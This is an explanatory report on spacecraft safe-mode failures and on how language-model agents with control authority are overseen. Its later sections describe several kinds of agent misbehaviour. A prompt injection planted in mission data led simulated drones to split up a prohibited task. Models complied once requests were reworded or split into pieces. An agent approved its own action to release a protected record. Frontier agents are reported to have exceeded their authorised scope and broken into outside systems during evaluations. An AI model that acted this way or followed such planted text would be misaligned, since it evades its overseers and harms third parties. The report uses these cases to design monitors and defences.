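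Some fallbacks take away information that operators need. On Lewis, a small NASA satellite, any automatic switch to the spare processor also cleared the settings that turned on the transmitter. Operators then received no telemetry until they reloaded the settings.

To restore normal operation, operators first look at the telemetry from just before the fault. They then check the equipment needed for the next step and bring functions back one at a time. They should restore the agent last, because its plan is out of date and may contain the mistake that caused the fault. This takes time, and Lewis's safe mode was meant to last at least 72 hours without help.

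### Lewis and the unstable axis

Lewis launched on August 23, 1997. Two days later, after a gap in contact, operators found it out of control with its battery partly drained. They put it into safe mode, watched it hold steady for four hours, and left for the night. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) gives their absence as nine hours in one place and twelve in another. To save money, the contractor, TRW, had only one crew, and NASA's managers did not know this.

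In safe mode, Lewis pointed its intermediate axis at the sun, a state it could not hold. A rigid object can rotate steadily about the axis that is hardest to turn it around, or the one that is easiest, but not about the intermediate one. Throwing a book into the air with a spin about each axis shows this.

If nothing corrects the motion, a small wobble grows by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, where:

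λ = ω × √[(I₂ − I₁)(I₃ − I₂) / (I₁ × I₃)]

Here ω is the rate of spin about the intermediate axis, and I₁, I₂ and I₃ measure how hard the object is to turn about each axis, from easiest to hardest. With invented values of 80, 100 and 120, the wobble grows tenfold every 11 minutes at a spin of 1 degree per second, and every 108 minutes at a tenth of that speed. A spacecraft that has barely begun to spin can therefore look stable for hours.

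Lewis had thrusters to correct the wobble, but in safe mode it used a single gyroscope unit that could not sense rotation about the intermediate axis. A slight imbalance between the thrusters probably started a spin that the software could not detect. As the spin passed into another axis, the thrusters fired more and more to correct it. The processor had instructions to shut down thrusters that fired excessively, so it disabled one set and then the spare, and Lewis turned its solar panels edge-on to the sun.

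When the crew returned, Lewis was spinning about twice a minute and its battery was 72% discharged. At the next contact they sent three short thruster commands but addressed two incorrectly, and only one ran. They never heard from the satellite again, and it fell back into the atmosphere a month later.

TRW had simulated safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours, but the simulation left out any thruster imbalance or initial spin. It also assumed a higher orbit, with less air drag, that Lewis had not yet reached. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes. Engineers on a commercial spacecraft of very similar design had found the instability in their own analysis and used more than one gyroscope unit in that spacecraft's safe mode.

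NASA also blames the operators for not declaring an emergency, which would have justified more staff and more ground stations. Someone on duty might have turned the thrusters back on before the battery ran down. But safe mode would still have been unstable, so the operators would have had to keep monitoring a spacecraft that was supposed to be safe without intervention for three days.

### SOHO and the gyroscope that was switched off

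The operators of SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, made nearly the opposite mistake in June 1998. They had at least 48 hours in safe mode to work out what was wrong, and they left it within a few hours. The investigation report, NASA/ESA (1998), gives the following sequence, in US Eastern time:

| June 24–25 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:16 | Gyroscope B, left on the wrong setting, shows 20 times the true roll rate and triggers safe mode |
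| 22:16 | Operators start the return to normal control, using Gyroscope A |
| 22:35 | The thrusters spin the spacecraft up, and Gyroscope B correctly triggers safe mode again |
| 23:53 | Operators decide that Gyroscope B is faulty and switch it off |
| 00:38 | SOHO has tilted more than 5 degrees from the sun and enters safe mode a third time |
| 00:44 | The ground loses contact |

Gyroscope A was not spinning because the team had stopped it to make it last longer. The onboard software was supposed to restart it whenever SOHO entered safe mode, but an engineer had modified the list of commands that stopped it and left out the one that enabled the restart. Safe mode ran on a hardwired circuit that did not need the main computer, which is a good protection against software errors, but the gyroscope restart still made it depend on one software setting.

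A working gyroscope shows a slight drift even when the spacecraft is still, so the computer subtracts a known correction, in this case about 0.6 degrees per hour. Gyroscope A was stopped and read zero, so after the subtraction SOHO appeared to be turning slowly. In 15 minutes the apparent error reached about 0.15 degrees, and the computer fired the thrusters to correct it. Gyroscope A still read zero, so the error appeared to remain and the firing continued.

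The operators now had one gyroscope reading zero and another showing a changing rotation, and they wrongly trusted the one reading zero. Firing the thrusters should change the rotation, so a reading that stays at exactly zero is suspicious. SOHO had also stored its last telemetry from before each entry into safe mode, which would have shown that Gyroscope A had stopped. Nobody looked at it, partly because the control centre's software couldn't display it conveniently, a problem reported in 1994. Nobody convened the formal review that should have come before any decision that a key component had failed.

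Haste made these problems worse. The team began the second recovery 46 minutes after SOHO had re-entered safe mode, because it had a crowded schedule of manoeuvres. In March, a similar shortcut had triggered safe mode again without lasting damage, which NASA and ESA think gave the operators false confidence. Engineers recovered SOHO later in 1998.

The flight software could have blocked any exit from safe mode until it had confirmation that Gyroscope A was spinning. Operators would need a way to override this check in case the confirmation failed. Making them wait longer would be a worse rule, because waiting caused the loss of the Lewis spacecraft.

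### How Hitomi's safe mode broke it apart

On March 26, 2016, Hitomi turned towards a new target. Its software normally combined gyroscope and star tracker readings, and used the star tracker to estimate the gyroscopes' error. After each turn, this estimate briefly jumped and then settled as star tracker data came in. This time, the star tracker apparently found the stars but lost them almost immediately, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour.

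The satellite was still, but after subtracting the false error, the software calculated that it was rotating. The software used the reaction wheels to counter this apparent rotation, which made the satellite actually rotate. The star tracker was working again a few minutes later, but the software rejected any reading more than 1 degree from its own estimate. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the difference passed 1 degree in less than three minutes.

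Hitomi rejected odd readings so that noise in the star tracker would not disturb observations, and it used a jumpy estimate so that it could resume work sooner after a turn. But it did not use its sun sensor to check its orientation in normal operation. Telemetry from three contacts, the first almost five hours before the satellite broke up, showed that it was pointing the wrong way.

The reaction wheels slowly approached the limit of the momentum they could store, and the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thruster settings were wrong. JAXA concluded from simulations that the thrusters fired in an unexpected direction and spun the satellite faster. The solar panel mounts would fail at a spin rate of about 150 degrees per second, and the extended structure holding some of the instruments would fail at 90 to 125. The satellite broke up at about 10:37 Japanese time, roughly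 half an hour after the last contact.

Spaceflight101's *Chain of onboard Failures responsible for sending Hitomi Observatory into Deathly Tumble* reported, while the investigation was still under way, that investigators were looking at thruster settings updated after a structure on the satellite had extended. An update at that point makes sense because extending the structure changes how the satellite turns. The same site's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* reported that the final inquiry found a lack of documentation for how people created commands.

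A sun sensor check could have detected the false rotation hours earlier. In normal operation, the sun was never more than 30 degrees from one side of the satellite, and a rotation of 22 degrees per hour would have taken it out of that range within about three hours. But the check alone might only have made the satellite break up sooner, because it would have triggered the same safe mode with the same thruster settings.

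The settings needed their own test before anyone relied on them. Safe mode can go unused for months, so an error in it can stay hidden much longer than one in software that runs every day. The simplest precaution is to test the exact settings in a simulation of the satellite in its current shape before sending them.

The software could also have stopped the thrusters once the rotation was clearly getting faster. Shutting down the thrusters on Lewis left the spacecraft with no control, but it was turning at about 12 degrees per second, well below the speeds that tore Hitomi apart, and it stayed intact. Stopping the thrusters is therefore reasonable if they are making things worse, provided the spacecraft can keep enough power or has another way to slow itself.

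### When stopping is not an option

A lander has no safe state to hold during descent. If its engine stops 1,000 metres above the Moon while it is descending at 20 m/s, it will hit the surface 25 seconds later at about 60 m/s. Beresheet's reboot was fatal because it happened during descent; the same reboot a week earlier might have been only a nuisance.

Orbit insertion is similar, because a spacecraft that doesn't slow down in time flies past the planet. Suppose it has to slow by 1,000 m/s to reach its planned orbit, and by at least 700 m/s for the planet's gravity to hold it. The main engine slows it by 0.8 m/s every second, so the planned burn takes about 21 minutes. If the computer fails after ten minutes, the spacecraft has slowed by 480 m/s and is still 220 m/s short of the minimum.

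If the spacecraft enters safe mode and waits for the ground, it will fly past the planet. If a second computer restarts the engine within a minute, less than five more minutes of burning will be enough to put the spacecraft in orbit. If the engine itself has failed, smaller thrusters with a quarter of its force would need about 18 minutes. In practice a late burn is somewhat less effective, and the orbit would be poor, but operators could correct it over the following weeks.

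To continue the burn, the second computer needs a record of how much speed the spacecraft has already lost. It also needs different rules about faults. During the burn, the software should react to a problem only if reacting is less dangerous than carrying on. For example, it can leave an overheating camera until later, but a fuel leak may justify changing engines. NEAR's software aborted its burn at Eros because of a harmless jolt.

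Designers can plan the loss of function in steps. A lander might work like this:

| What fails | What the lander does |
|---|---|
| The agent choosing a landing site | Conventional guidance continues to the last approved site |
| The camera that detects rocks | It lands at a site that people chose from maps |
| The altimeter, in the last seconds | It estimates its height from the last good reading and its acceleration |
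| The main computer | A spare that has been running the same program takes over |

Each step has drawbacks. If the estimated speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s, the height estimate will be off by 10 metres after 20 seconds without an altimeter, which could still mean a hard landing. Each step also adds software that needs testing and may not run in flight until it is needed.

A nuclear reactor falls between these cases. It can stop its chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, or roughly 200 megawatts for a large reactor. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed after an earthquake, but a tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted. An aircraft is more like the lander. When Air France 447 lost its speed readings, the flight computers dropped some of their protections, leaving the crew with a flyable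 aircraft that could stall.

### DART

All of these fallbacks leave something for people to do once the vehicle is safe. NASA tried leaving people out with DART, a spacecraft launched on April 15, 2005 to approach MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite. DART could not receive commands. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the designers considered this consistent with the aim of demonstrating autonomy. DART's software was mostly a timed sequence of fixed commands, inherited from a rocket, so it was less flexible than an agent.

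DART's flight lasted less than half of its planned 24 hours. Its satellite navigation receiver measured speed with an error of about 0.6 m/s, which adds up to 108 metres over three minutes if left uncorrected. About every three minutes, the estimated and measured positions disagreed so much that the software discarded its estimate and restarted with the same faulty speed. DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that were not real, which used far too much fuel.

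A more accurate sensor should have taken over near the target. To switch on that sensor's distance measurement, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius, about 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, DART could steer accurately towards MUBLCOM but had no accurate measurement of the distance to it.

DART's collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data. At the moment of collision, DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving backwards. The spacecraft then began its departure with no record of the collision. MUBLCOM survived and returned to service, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for flight near the target.

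Operators had noticed the navigation trouble before the final approach, when DART was about 40 kilometres behind its target. A single command to hold position or leave would probably have prevented the collision. It would not have saved the whole mission, because the navigation error would have remained.

DART's failure also had causes that a command receiver would not have fixed. The simulated navigation receiver measured speed perfectly, so tests didn't reveal the problem, and a late change to the software made it give too much weight to its own estimates. NASA recommended that similar spacecraft carry a collision sensor fully independent of their main navigation sensors. DART's engineers had mainly considered complete equipment failures, so NASA also told designers to consider equipment that works badly.

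### AstroForge and Autonomy-1

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans another flight without commands. Its Autonomy-1 spacecraft will send telemetry to Earth but receive nothing back, according to *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026). The company's autonomy system, Solo, will run in shadow mode first. As of September 23, 2026, the launch was planned for 2027.

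AstroForge says Autonomy-1 will be the first mission to finish everything after separation from its rocket "without a single command from the ground". DART also flew without commands but failed, so the claim depends on Autonomy-1 completing its mission.

One argument for such missions is that ground control is expensive and hard to scale. NASA, which is developing its own onboard navigation system for a lunar flight in late 2027, says that communication networks are becoming congested and that deep-space missions need a "standing army" of people.

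AstroForge also had trouble contacting its Brokkr-1 satellite after it launched in April 2023. The company needed 20 days to get a signal from it, according to Payload's *AstroForge Provides an Update on its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission*. A spacecraft that could continue its mission without contact would have lost less time.

Security is another argument for leaving out the command receiver. Nobody can take over a spacecraft by radio if it can't receive commands, although an attacker could still tamper with its software before launch or send false navigation signals. Leaving out the receiver also prevents operators from sending mistaken commands, as happened when SOHO's operators switched off the working gyroscope and when Beresheet's controllers sent the command that led to the spacecraft's reboot.

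Most of the savings come from not using the receiver, which weakens the cost argument for leaving it out. AstroForge could fit one and use it only if something went wrong. It will need ground antennas to receive telemetry anyway. The company already offers a compromise. SatNow's *AstroForge Advances DeepSpace Bus for Commercial Deep Space Payload Missions* says the company's standard spacecraft can operate for more than a week without contact and still accept software updates.

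A spacecraft without a receiver cannot get help from the ground while in safe mode, so its software must find the cause of the fault itself and decide when to resume. If it resumes with the same faulty sensor, it may repeat the fault until the fuel runs out, much as DART repeated its resets. Operators might see what was wrong in the telemetry but be unable to do anything. A faulty transmitter could also keep interfering with other users, which is one reason international radio rules require spacecraft to be able to stop transmitting on command.

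Whether a receiver is worth having depends on how often a command would save the mission. The operator should keep it if:

s × V > C + e × V

Here s is the chance that a command saves the mission, e is the chance that a mistaken or hostile command ruins it, V is the mission's value, and C is the cost of the receiver and its operators. If V is $20 million, C is $500,000 and e is 1%, the receiver pays for itself when s is above 3.5%. These numbers are invented, but new spacecraft very often need help. Lewis had about twelve anomalies in its first four days, and its operators resolved all but four.

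AstroForge has little flight experience to suggest that its spacecraft would need less. Aerospace America reported in June 2026 that the company had finished building DeepSpace-2, about 15 months after losing its previous spacecraft. Removing the receiver makes more sense on the fiftieth copy of a proven design than on an early copy, because s should fall as engineers find and fix faults, and the savings on staff grow with the fleet.

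A spacecraft that fails far from anything else mostly harms its owner, but one that fails near other spacecraft can hit them, as DART did when it struck a working satellite. A restricted receiver would be a better choice for missions near other spacecraft. It could accept only a few authenticated commands, such as to stop the engine, move away or return to an earlier version of the software. It would be less secure than having no receiver, since an attacker who obtained the codes could stop the mission, but they could not steer the spacecraft into something else.

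## Language-model agents with access to controls

A spacecraft receiver that accepts only authenticated commands keeps out attackers who lack the codes. A language model that can operate the spacecraft may give them another way in, because it takes instructions in ordinary language and can follow ones hidden in what it reads, such as a maintenance report, a web page or another operator's message. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

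### What a language model changes

Earth Observing-1's planner accepted only the goals and activities in its own model, so it could not have acted on a sentence in a report. A language model is useful because it can read the report, but this means engineers can't list its possible inputs in advance and can test only a tiny share of them.

A language-model agent can respond differently to the same request, so passing a test once is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a planner or a fixed neural network.

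Language models can also make false statements that sound right. In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a general model about a spacecraft's condition. It replied that attitude control, communications and computing were all working normally, but the data came from a test platform that reproduced only a power system.

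Finally, the supplier may replace a model that an operator has spent months testing, leaving the operator with test results for a model no longer in use. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that buyers who can't retrain a model can still control the interface between it and the systems it acts on. An operator could also run a fixed copy of an open model, but would then miss later improvements.

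How much these problems matter depends on the model's role. It can advise people, make plans that conventional controllers carry out, or design a controller that runs on the spacecraft while the model stays on the ground.

### An adviser to satellite operators

SpaceHMchat, which Di and colleagues built at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, advises the teams that look after satellite power systems. An operator asks questions in ordinary words, and the system helps with four tasks:

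| Task | How the model does it | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the operating condition | Follows a decision tree that people wrote | 50 of 50 correct, in about 3 seconds each |
| Detect anomalies | Chooses and runs conventional detection programs | 49 of 50 tasks completed at the first attempt |
| Locate the fault | Uses a model trained further on examples of faults | 89.4% correct, in about 49 seconds each |
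| Suggest a repair | Searches manuals, past reports and the web | 939 of 965 citations led to a document |

The tests used hardware on the ground, into which the engineers could inject 17 types of fault.

The perfect score for the operating condition is largely due to the decision tree. The tree first checks whether the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, which would mean that the satellite is in sunlight, and then makes similar checks on currents. Without the tree, a general model could not give correct answers. A short conventional program could follow the same tree, so the model mainly adds a conversational interface.

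The anomaly result shows that the model can run the detection programs. Di and colleagues left out the number of anomalies those programs found because it depends on the program chosen.

SpaceHMchat is weakest at locating faults. If a constellation had 200 faults a year, it would misdiagnose about 21 of them at this accuracy, and each wrong diagnosis would come with a written explanation. Di and colleagues want junior assistants to handle routine cases so that senior experts can concentrate on difficult ones. But a junior assistant is less likely than an expert to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and a case may look routine only because the model has misdiagnosed it. It would be safer to require an expert whenever the proposed repair is hard to reverse.

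People keep all authority over the spacecraft, and Di and colleagues ruled out a fully autonomous agent. They expect later systems to issue repair commands directly if models exceed human ability and someone settles who is responsible for mistakes. The web search would then be a bigger concern, because a hostile page could influence a model that sends commands.

### A planner above conventional controllers

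*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. A language model on each vehicle turned the commander's orders into structured actions, such as surveying a certain area with a certain camera. Conventional controllers handled navigation and collision avoidance.

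The orders prohibited compiling a complete profile of a protected site without approval. The researchers planted a note in the mission data with instructions for the vehicles to divide the work. Each vehicle collected one part of the profile, using a permitted sensor and staying below its own transmission limit.

The monitors on the individual vehicles detected none of the three resulting violations. Together, the vehicles had completed the prohibited profile and exceeded the mission's limit on radio transmissions, and one had entered a sensitive zone without authorisation from the command node. A mission-level monitor that combined their reports detected all three. Starlink's manoeuvres add up similarly, but nobody arranges them to get around a limit.

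A mission-level monitor depends on receiving the reports. The researchers repeated the mission twice, once with one report lost and once with one vehicle jammed. An ordinary central monitor wrongly cleared three violations across the two runs. The researchers' own system, which numbers every report and keeps a separate clock to detect gaps and silences, returned "unknown" in those three cases.

The time limit after which silence counts as a fault is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. A limit of 2 seconds produced about 2.9 false alarms per mission, and 5 seconds about 0.5. A limit of 10 seconds produced none, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to detect jamming. For satellites, a monitor on the ground would need the contact schedule to recognise normal silences, and could still report a fault too late. A satellite fleet would need to run such a monitor on board,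 using radio links between the satellites.

All of this was simulated with known answers, and the monitor already had rules against the combinations it detected. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a prohibited goal not written into the rules. Someone could also evade it by spreading the collection over several missions.

### A researcher that never commands the vehicle

AutoResearch, the system described in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026), uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find good settings for training a neural network to steer a spacecraft. The trained network would fly on the spacecraft without the language model.

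At each step, the model can propose an experiment or ask to stop. An experiment changes values in one marked part of the training program, such as the size of the network or the length of training. Before each experiment, the model must write down what result would count as a failure. It can't change the simulated physics or the evaluation. It may stop early only if it has reached the target, or has completed at least six experiments covering at least four kinds of setting.

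Training begins from random numbers, so the same settings produce a slightly different network each time. The model could mistake a lucky run for an improvement, so a separate program retrains the best candidates ten times and compares them with ten runs at standard settings.

Jain and Linares tried this on two simulated tasks, a rendezvous in which a spacecraft had to reach a target and a docking task in which it had to go around a forbidden sphere of 5-metre radius. The docking score is the average miss in metres plus a penalty for time spent inside the sphere, so lower is better.

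| | Rendezvous, average miss | Docking score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, ten runs | 4.04 m | 8.45 |
| Best random settings | 0.635 m, from 60 trials | 6.46, from 24 trials |
| Model's settings, ten new runs | 0.101 m | 0.38 |

Retraining changed which docking network the researchers chose. The best single run scored 0.33, but ten new runs with the same settings averaged 0.61. A wider network averaged 0.38 and was much more consistent.

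One of the docking settings switched a barrier-function filter on or off. The language model kept the filter on. The random search switched it off in more than half of its trials, and the spacecraft entered the sphere in every trial without the filter. Giving the model this switch was acceptable because the final check rejected any settings that led to even one entry, and the model could not edit that check.

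The language model's contribution is less clear. On the docking task, more training examples and longer training were enough to meet the target, and an engineer would probably have tried both early. On the rendezvous task, the random search covered shorter training times, which made it a weaker baseline. Jain and Linares also ran the model only once on each task, so another run might find worse settings.

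Still, this is the safest of the three positions for the model. Engineers can test the finished network for months before launch, and because the language model isn't on board, nobody can send it hidden instructions. But the network needs the same runtime assurance as any other learned controller.

### Narrow tools and separate rights

The two actions in AutoResearch are typed tools, which are commands with fixed fields that accept only certain kinds of value. A heater tool, for example, might accept one of four zones and a temperature between 5 and 20 °C. A model with only this tool can choose a bad temperature, but it can't fire a thruster. If it could write free-form commands instead, a program would have to recognise every dangerous one.

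Typed tools don't prevent dangerous combinations. In the swarm simulation, every action that resulted from the planted note had the correct format.

Operators should also grant read and write access separately. SpaceHMchat can diagnose a battery fault without being able to change anything on the satellite. If a model with write access also reads outside documents, whoever wrote those documents could influence the hardware. To limit this risk, an operator can have one model read the documents and fill in a form with fixed fields. A second program, which never receives the documents, then uses the form to decide whether to send a command. The form will leave out some useful details, and an instruction injected into the documents could still cause the model to enter a false value.

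An agent should not be able to approve its own actions. When Kekatos and colleagues tested their runtime-verification framework, they found that the agent had access to the approval tool. It gave itself permission to release a protected record, then released it. They changed the monitor to record who issued each approval and to accept only approvals from someone other than the agent.

These checks all happen before an action starts. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer that also monitors the action while it runs. In 1,000 simulated robot trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When changing conditions made an action unsafe partway through, the robot continued in 22.2% of cases with the layer and 100% without it. Systems that checked actions only beforehand blocked unauthorised ones about equally well but never detected the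 later changes. A 22% failure rate would be far too high for an engine burn, so a spacecraft would still need lower-level fault protection.

### One rule, from text to verdict

The runtime-verification framework of Kekatos and colleagues turns written policy into checks. One of their simulated agents plans medical evacuations under a rule that an aircraft displaying the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function.

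The agent makes four requests, and each looks acceptable alone:

| Request | Why it looks acceptable |
|---|---|
| Get the protective marking | The aircraft is on a medical flight |
| Plan a route across the front line | A protected aircraft may cross |
| Amend the cargo list | The cargo field still contains only the word "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition |
| Cross the line | Nothing about the crossing itself is unlawful |

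To catch the violation, engineers split the rule into three parts. The first uses a map to check whether the aircraft is beyond the line. The second uses a record of earlier events to check whether the aircraft received the marking and still has it. The third looks for certain words in the description to check whether it mentions non-medical cargo.

Before the agent's fourth request takes effect, the monitor applies it to a copy of its model of the mission. It then works out the verdict:

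verdict = satisfied, if the aircraft is not beyond the line

verdict = the worse of the history and text results, otherwise

From best to worst, the possible results are satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The two "presumably" results apply when a judgement rests on a guess, such as when a word suggests that a record contains personal details. The result in this case is "violated", so the monitor discards the copy, refuses the crossing and reports which checks led to the refusal for an operator to review.

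A similar rule for a satellite might prohibit manoeuvres within 24 hours of a close approach unless the other operator has agreed. The monitor would calculate the distance, look up when the approach was announced and check the other operator's message for agreement. The last check is the hardest because the reply may be ambiguous, such as "we agree in principle but are waiting for approval".

### Misses and costs

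Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor on nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences of requests:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one of the three | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Best pair | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Each request judged alone, without history | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
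| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Nine attacks are too few to establish a low miss rate, so the researchers also generated 400 random variations. The full monitor missed no attacks, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.8%. But the variations came from the same families of attack, which the researchers had designed against their own rules. The text check also uses only a fixed list of words, so an attacker could defeat it by calling the ammunition something else.

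A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, then did the planning. With injected instructions, it reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. It also reached a forbidden state in 1 of 12 runs without injected instructions, so this can happen without an attacker.

Each check took about 5 millionths of a second, but refusals hindered the model much more than this delay. In runs without an attack, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 requests, although the model could try something else after a refusal. In a larger simulation with a simple scripted planner, the monitor reduced the share of runs with a violation from 77% to zero, but completed deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. The monitor was correct to refuse the missing deliveries because the planner could not reach any permitted destination.

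The most serious problem was that the monitor did not cover every tool. Three of the five tools that could put a record in a new place bypassed the location check. The researchers found one of these gaps only because an agent happened to make requests in an unusual order. They now test every such tool by using it to put a record somewhere forbidden.

A spacecraft could have the same gap if the monitor checked direct thruster commands but not stored sequences containing them. Earth Observing-1's engineers avoided this by sending all the agent's commands through one software bridge. A monitor on that bridge would not need a separate connection to every tool, though it would still need to recognise every command that can fire a thruster.

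### Power, water and manufacturing

The same problems arise in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and factory robots. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) summarises the four principles as understanding the risks of AI, assessing the business case and the security of the data, setting up governance and assurance, and building safety and security practices into the systems. The association suggests that hospitals apply them to energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

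CISA and its partners warn that models of a plant's processes can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. For example, a water company might use a model that learned how much chlorine to add using data from several wet years. After a long drought, the river water may have changed and the model's recommended dose may be wrong, even though nobody has changed the software. The company can limit the damage by using a conventional controller to keep the dose within fixed bounds and a separate instrument to measure the chlorine in the treated water.

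In a factory, a model might read in the maintenance log that a sensor on a robot's safety gate often gives false alarms, and suggest ignoring the sensor. The stop circuit should therefore be separate hardware that the model cannot write to. On a power grid, several agents that each disconnect a small load could together destabilise the network, so the operator would need a check on the total load disconnected.

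One advantage of plants over spacecraft is that staff can often close a valve by hand if the software fails. But a mistake at a waterworks can harm thousands of people who had no part in deciding to use the model.

Published accounts of language models with direct authority over such equipment are hard to find. Deployments may still exist, because plant operators have good security reasons not to describe their controls. The documented cases elsewhere involve narrow authority. On the space station, ASTREA's model could change only one setting of another controller, and engineers reviewed Claude's routes before Perseverance drove them. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the US military's Thunderforge programme, whose first partners are two combatant commands, uses language-model agents for planning, wargaming and allocating resources, which is influential work but far removed from operating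 a valve or a thruster.

### Whether better models need fewer limits

Better models should make fewer ordinary mistakes, and they may be harder to mislead. Kekatos and colleagues tried the planted instructions for the swarm on seven models. Weaker open models followed them. The strongest commercial models refused when the request was stated openly, but complied when the researchers reworded it or split it into harmless-looking pieces. An operator who had tested only the original wording would have greatly overestimated these models' resistance.

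Operators are also likely to give a better model more to do. Suppose a model makes one harmful choice in 1,000 actions and takes 1,000 actions a year. If its successor makes one in 10,000 but takes 20,000 actions a year, the expected number of harmful choices rises from one to two a year. A monitor that stops 96% of them would reduce the expected number to 0.08. These rates are invented, and such rates would not predict the outcome of an attack, because an attacker can keep using whatever wording works.

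A more capable agent may find more ways around a check. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their frontier agents had gone beyond their authorised scope and broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations. Even a much weaker agent exposed a gap in the evacuation monitor by accident. Limits outside the model stay in place when the supplier changes the model, but the operator still has to test the new version.

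The best argument for fewer limits is that limits prevent useful work. AutoResearch's model, for instance, could not propose a new kind of network because it could change only the settings its designers had listed. A better model might use more freedom well, and loosening that limit would be fairly safe as long as the model still couldn't edit the final check. The argument is much weaker for write access to a thruster, because a single bad command can lose the spacecraft. A better model should also run into such limits less often, so keeping them would prevent less useful work.

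## Testing an agent and widening its authority in stages

An operator needs evidence that an agent can handle more freedom before loosening its limits, and this evidence is slow to collect. NASA's engineers ran their first spacecraft agent, the Remote Agent, thousands of times on the ground, but part of it froze within a day after it took control of a spacecraft in May 1999.

### The Remote Agent

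The spacecraft was Deep Space 1, which NASA had launched in October 1998 to try out new technology. According to *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, operators gave the agent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours and spending an hour a day on navigation, instead of timed commands.

The agent's planner chose activities that would meet the goals and scheduled them. A plan had only 15 to 25 activities but took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on the spacecraft's slow processor. The executive then broke each activity into commands and sent them to the flight software one at a time.

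A diagnosis module called Livingstone monitored the commands and compared the sensor readings with a model of the hardware. When the executive switched on the camera, for example, Livingstone predicted what the switch and current sensors should show. If the readings didn't match, it searched for the most likely cause and suggested a repair, such as resending the command or resetting a device. If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

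All messages between the agent and the flight software went through a gateway, the Remote Agent Experiment Manager. A single command from the ground or from onboard fault protection made the gateway cut off the agent's communication and then stop its program. The gateway belonged to the conventional flight software, so it did not depend on the agent's cooperation. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues say in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this helped convince the mission's managers that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

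Fault protection also stayed on, but with slightly looser thresholds than the agent's, so the agent had the first chance to fix a problem. If the agent took too long, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the problem.

### A pyramid of tests

The engineers tested the agent on a series of increasingly realistic testbeds. The main ones were:

| Testbed | Equipment | Processor speed compared with the spacecraft | Tests |
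|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Simple simulators | 35 times | 269 of the planner, for each of six releases |
| Babybed | Simple simulators | 7 times | More than 300, for each of six releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor and the mission's own simulators | Same | 10 |
| Hotbench | Flight processor and some spare flight hardware | Same | 10, for each of two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight processor and some spare flight hardware | Same | 2 |

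This arrangement is a test pyramid, with many quick tests at the bottom and a few realistic ones at the top. The simple simulators could also skip idle time, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. The Hotbench ran in real time, was hard to set up and was in heavy demand from the rest of the mission, so the team ran only ten tests on it in four weeks.

The engineers ran each test on the cheapest testbed they expected to give a reliable answer. This was reasonable because the agent used the same interface to the flight software on all of them. They reserved the top two testbeds for the planned course of the experiment and a few safety checks. In one of these checks, they made the agent use too much memory, processor time and radio capacity to see how this would affect the rest of the spacecraft.

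The drawback was that they tested most unexpected situations where the hardware and timing were least realistic.

### Two runs on Deep Space 1

The original schedule widened the agent's authority in two steps. In a 12-hour run, the agent would carry out a plan that people on the ground had prepared. It would then make its own plans in a six-day run, which the team later shortened to two days.

On May 6, 1999, before the experiment began, a fault put the spacecraft in safe mode. Recovery took about a week and preparing for an asteroid encounter required another, which left only one week for the experiment, so the managers skipped the 12-hour run. Bernard and colleagues present this as a sign of confidence in the agent, but it also shows how easily a tight schedule can remove a test stage.

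The agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on May 17. The team immediately became worried because its planner was searching for a plan differently than it had on the Papabed the day before. The difference was harmless and arose because the two runs had different lists of asteroids to photograph. The agent then handled a simulated camera fault, made a new plan, took its pictures and started the ion engine.

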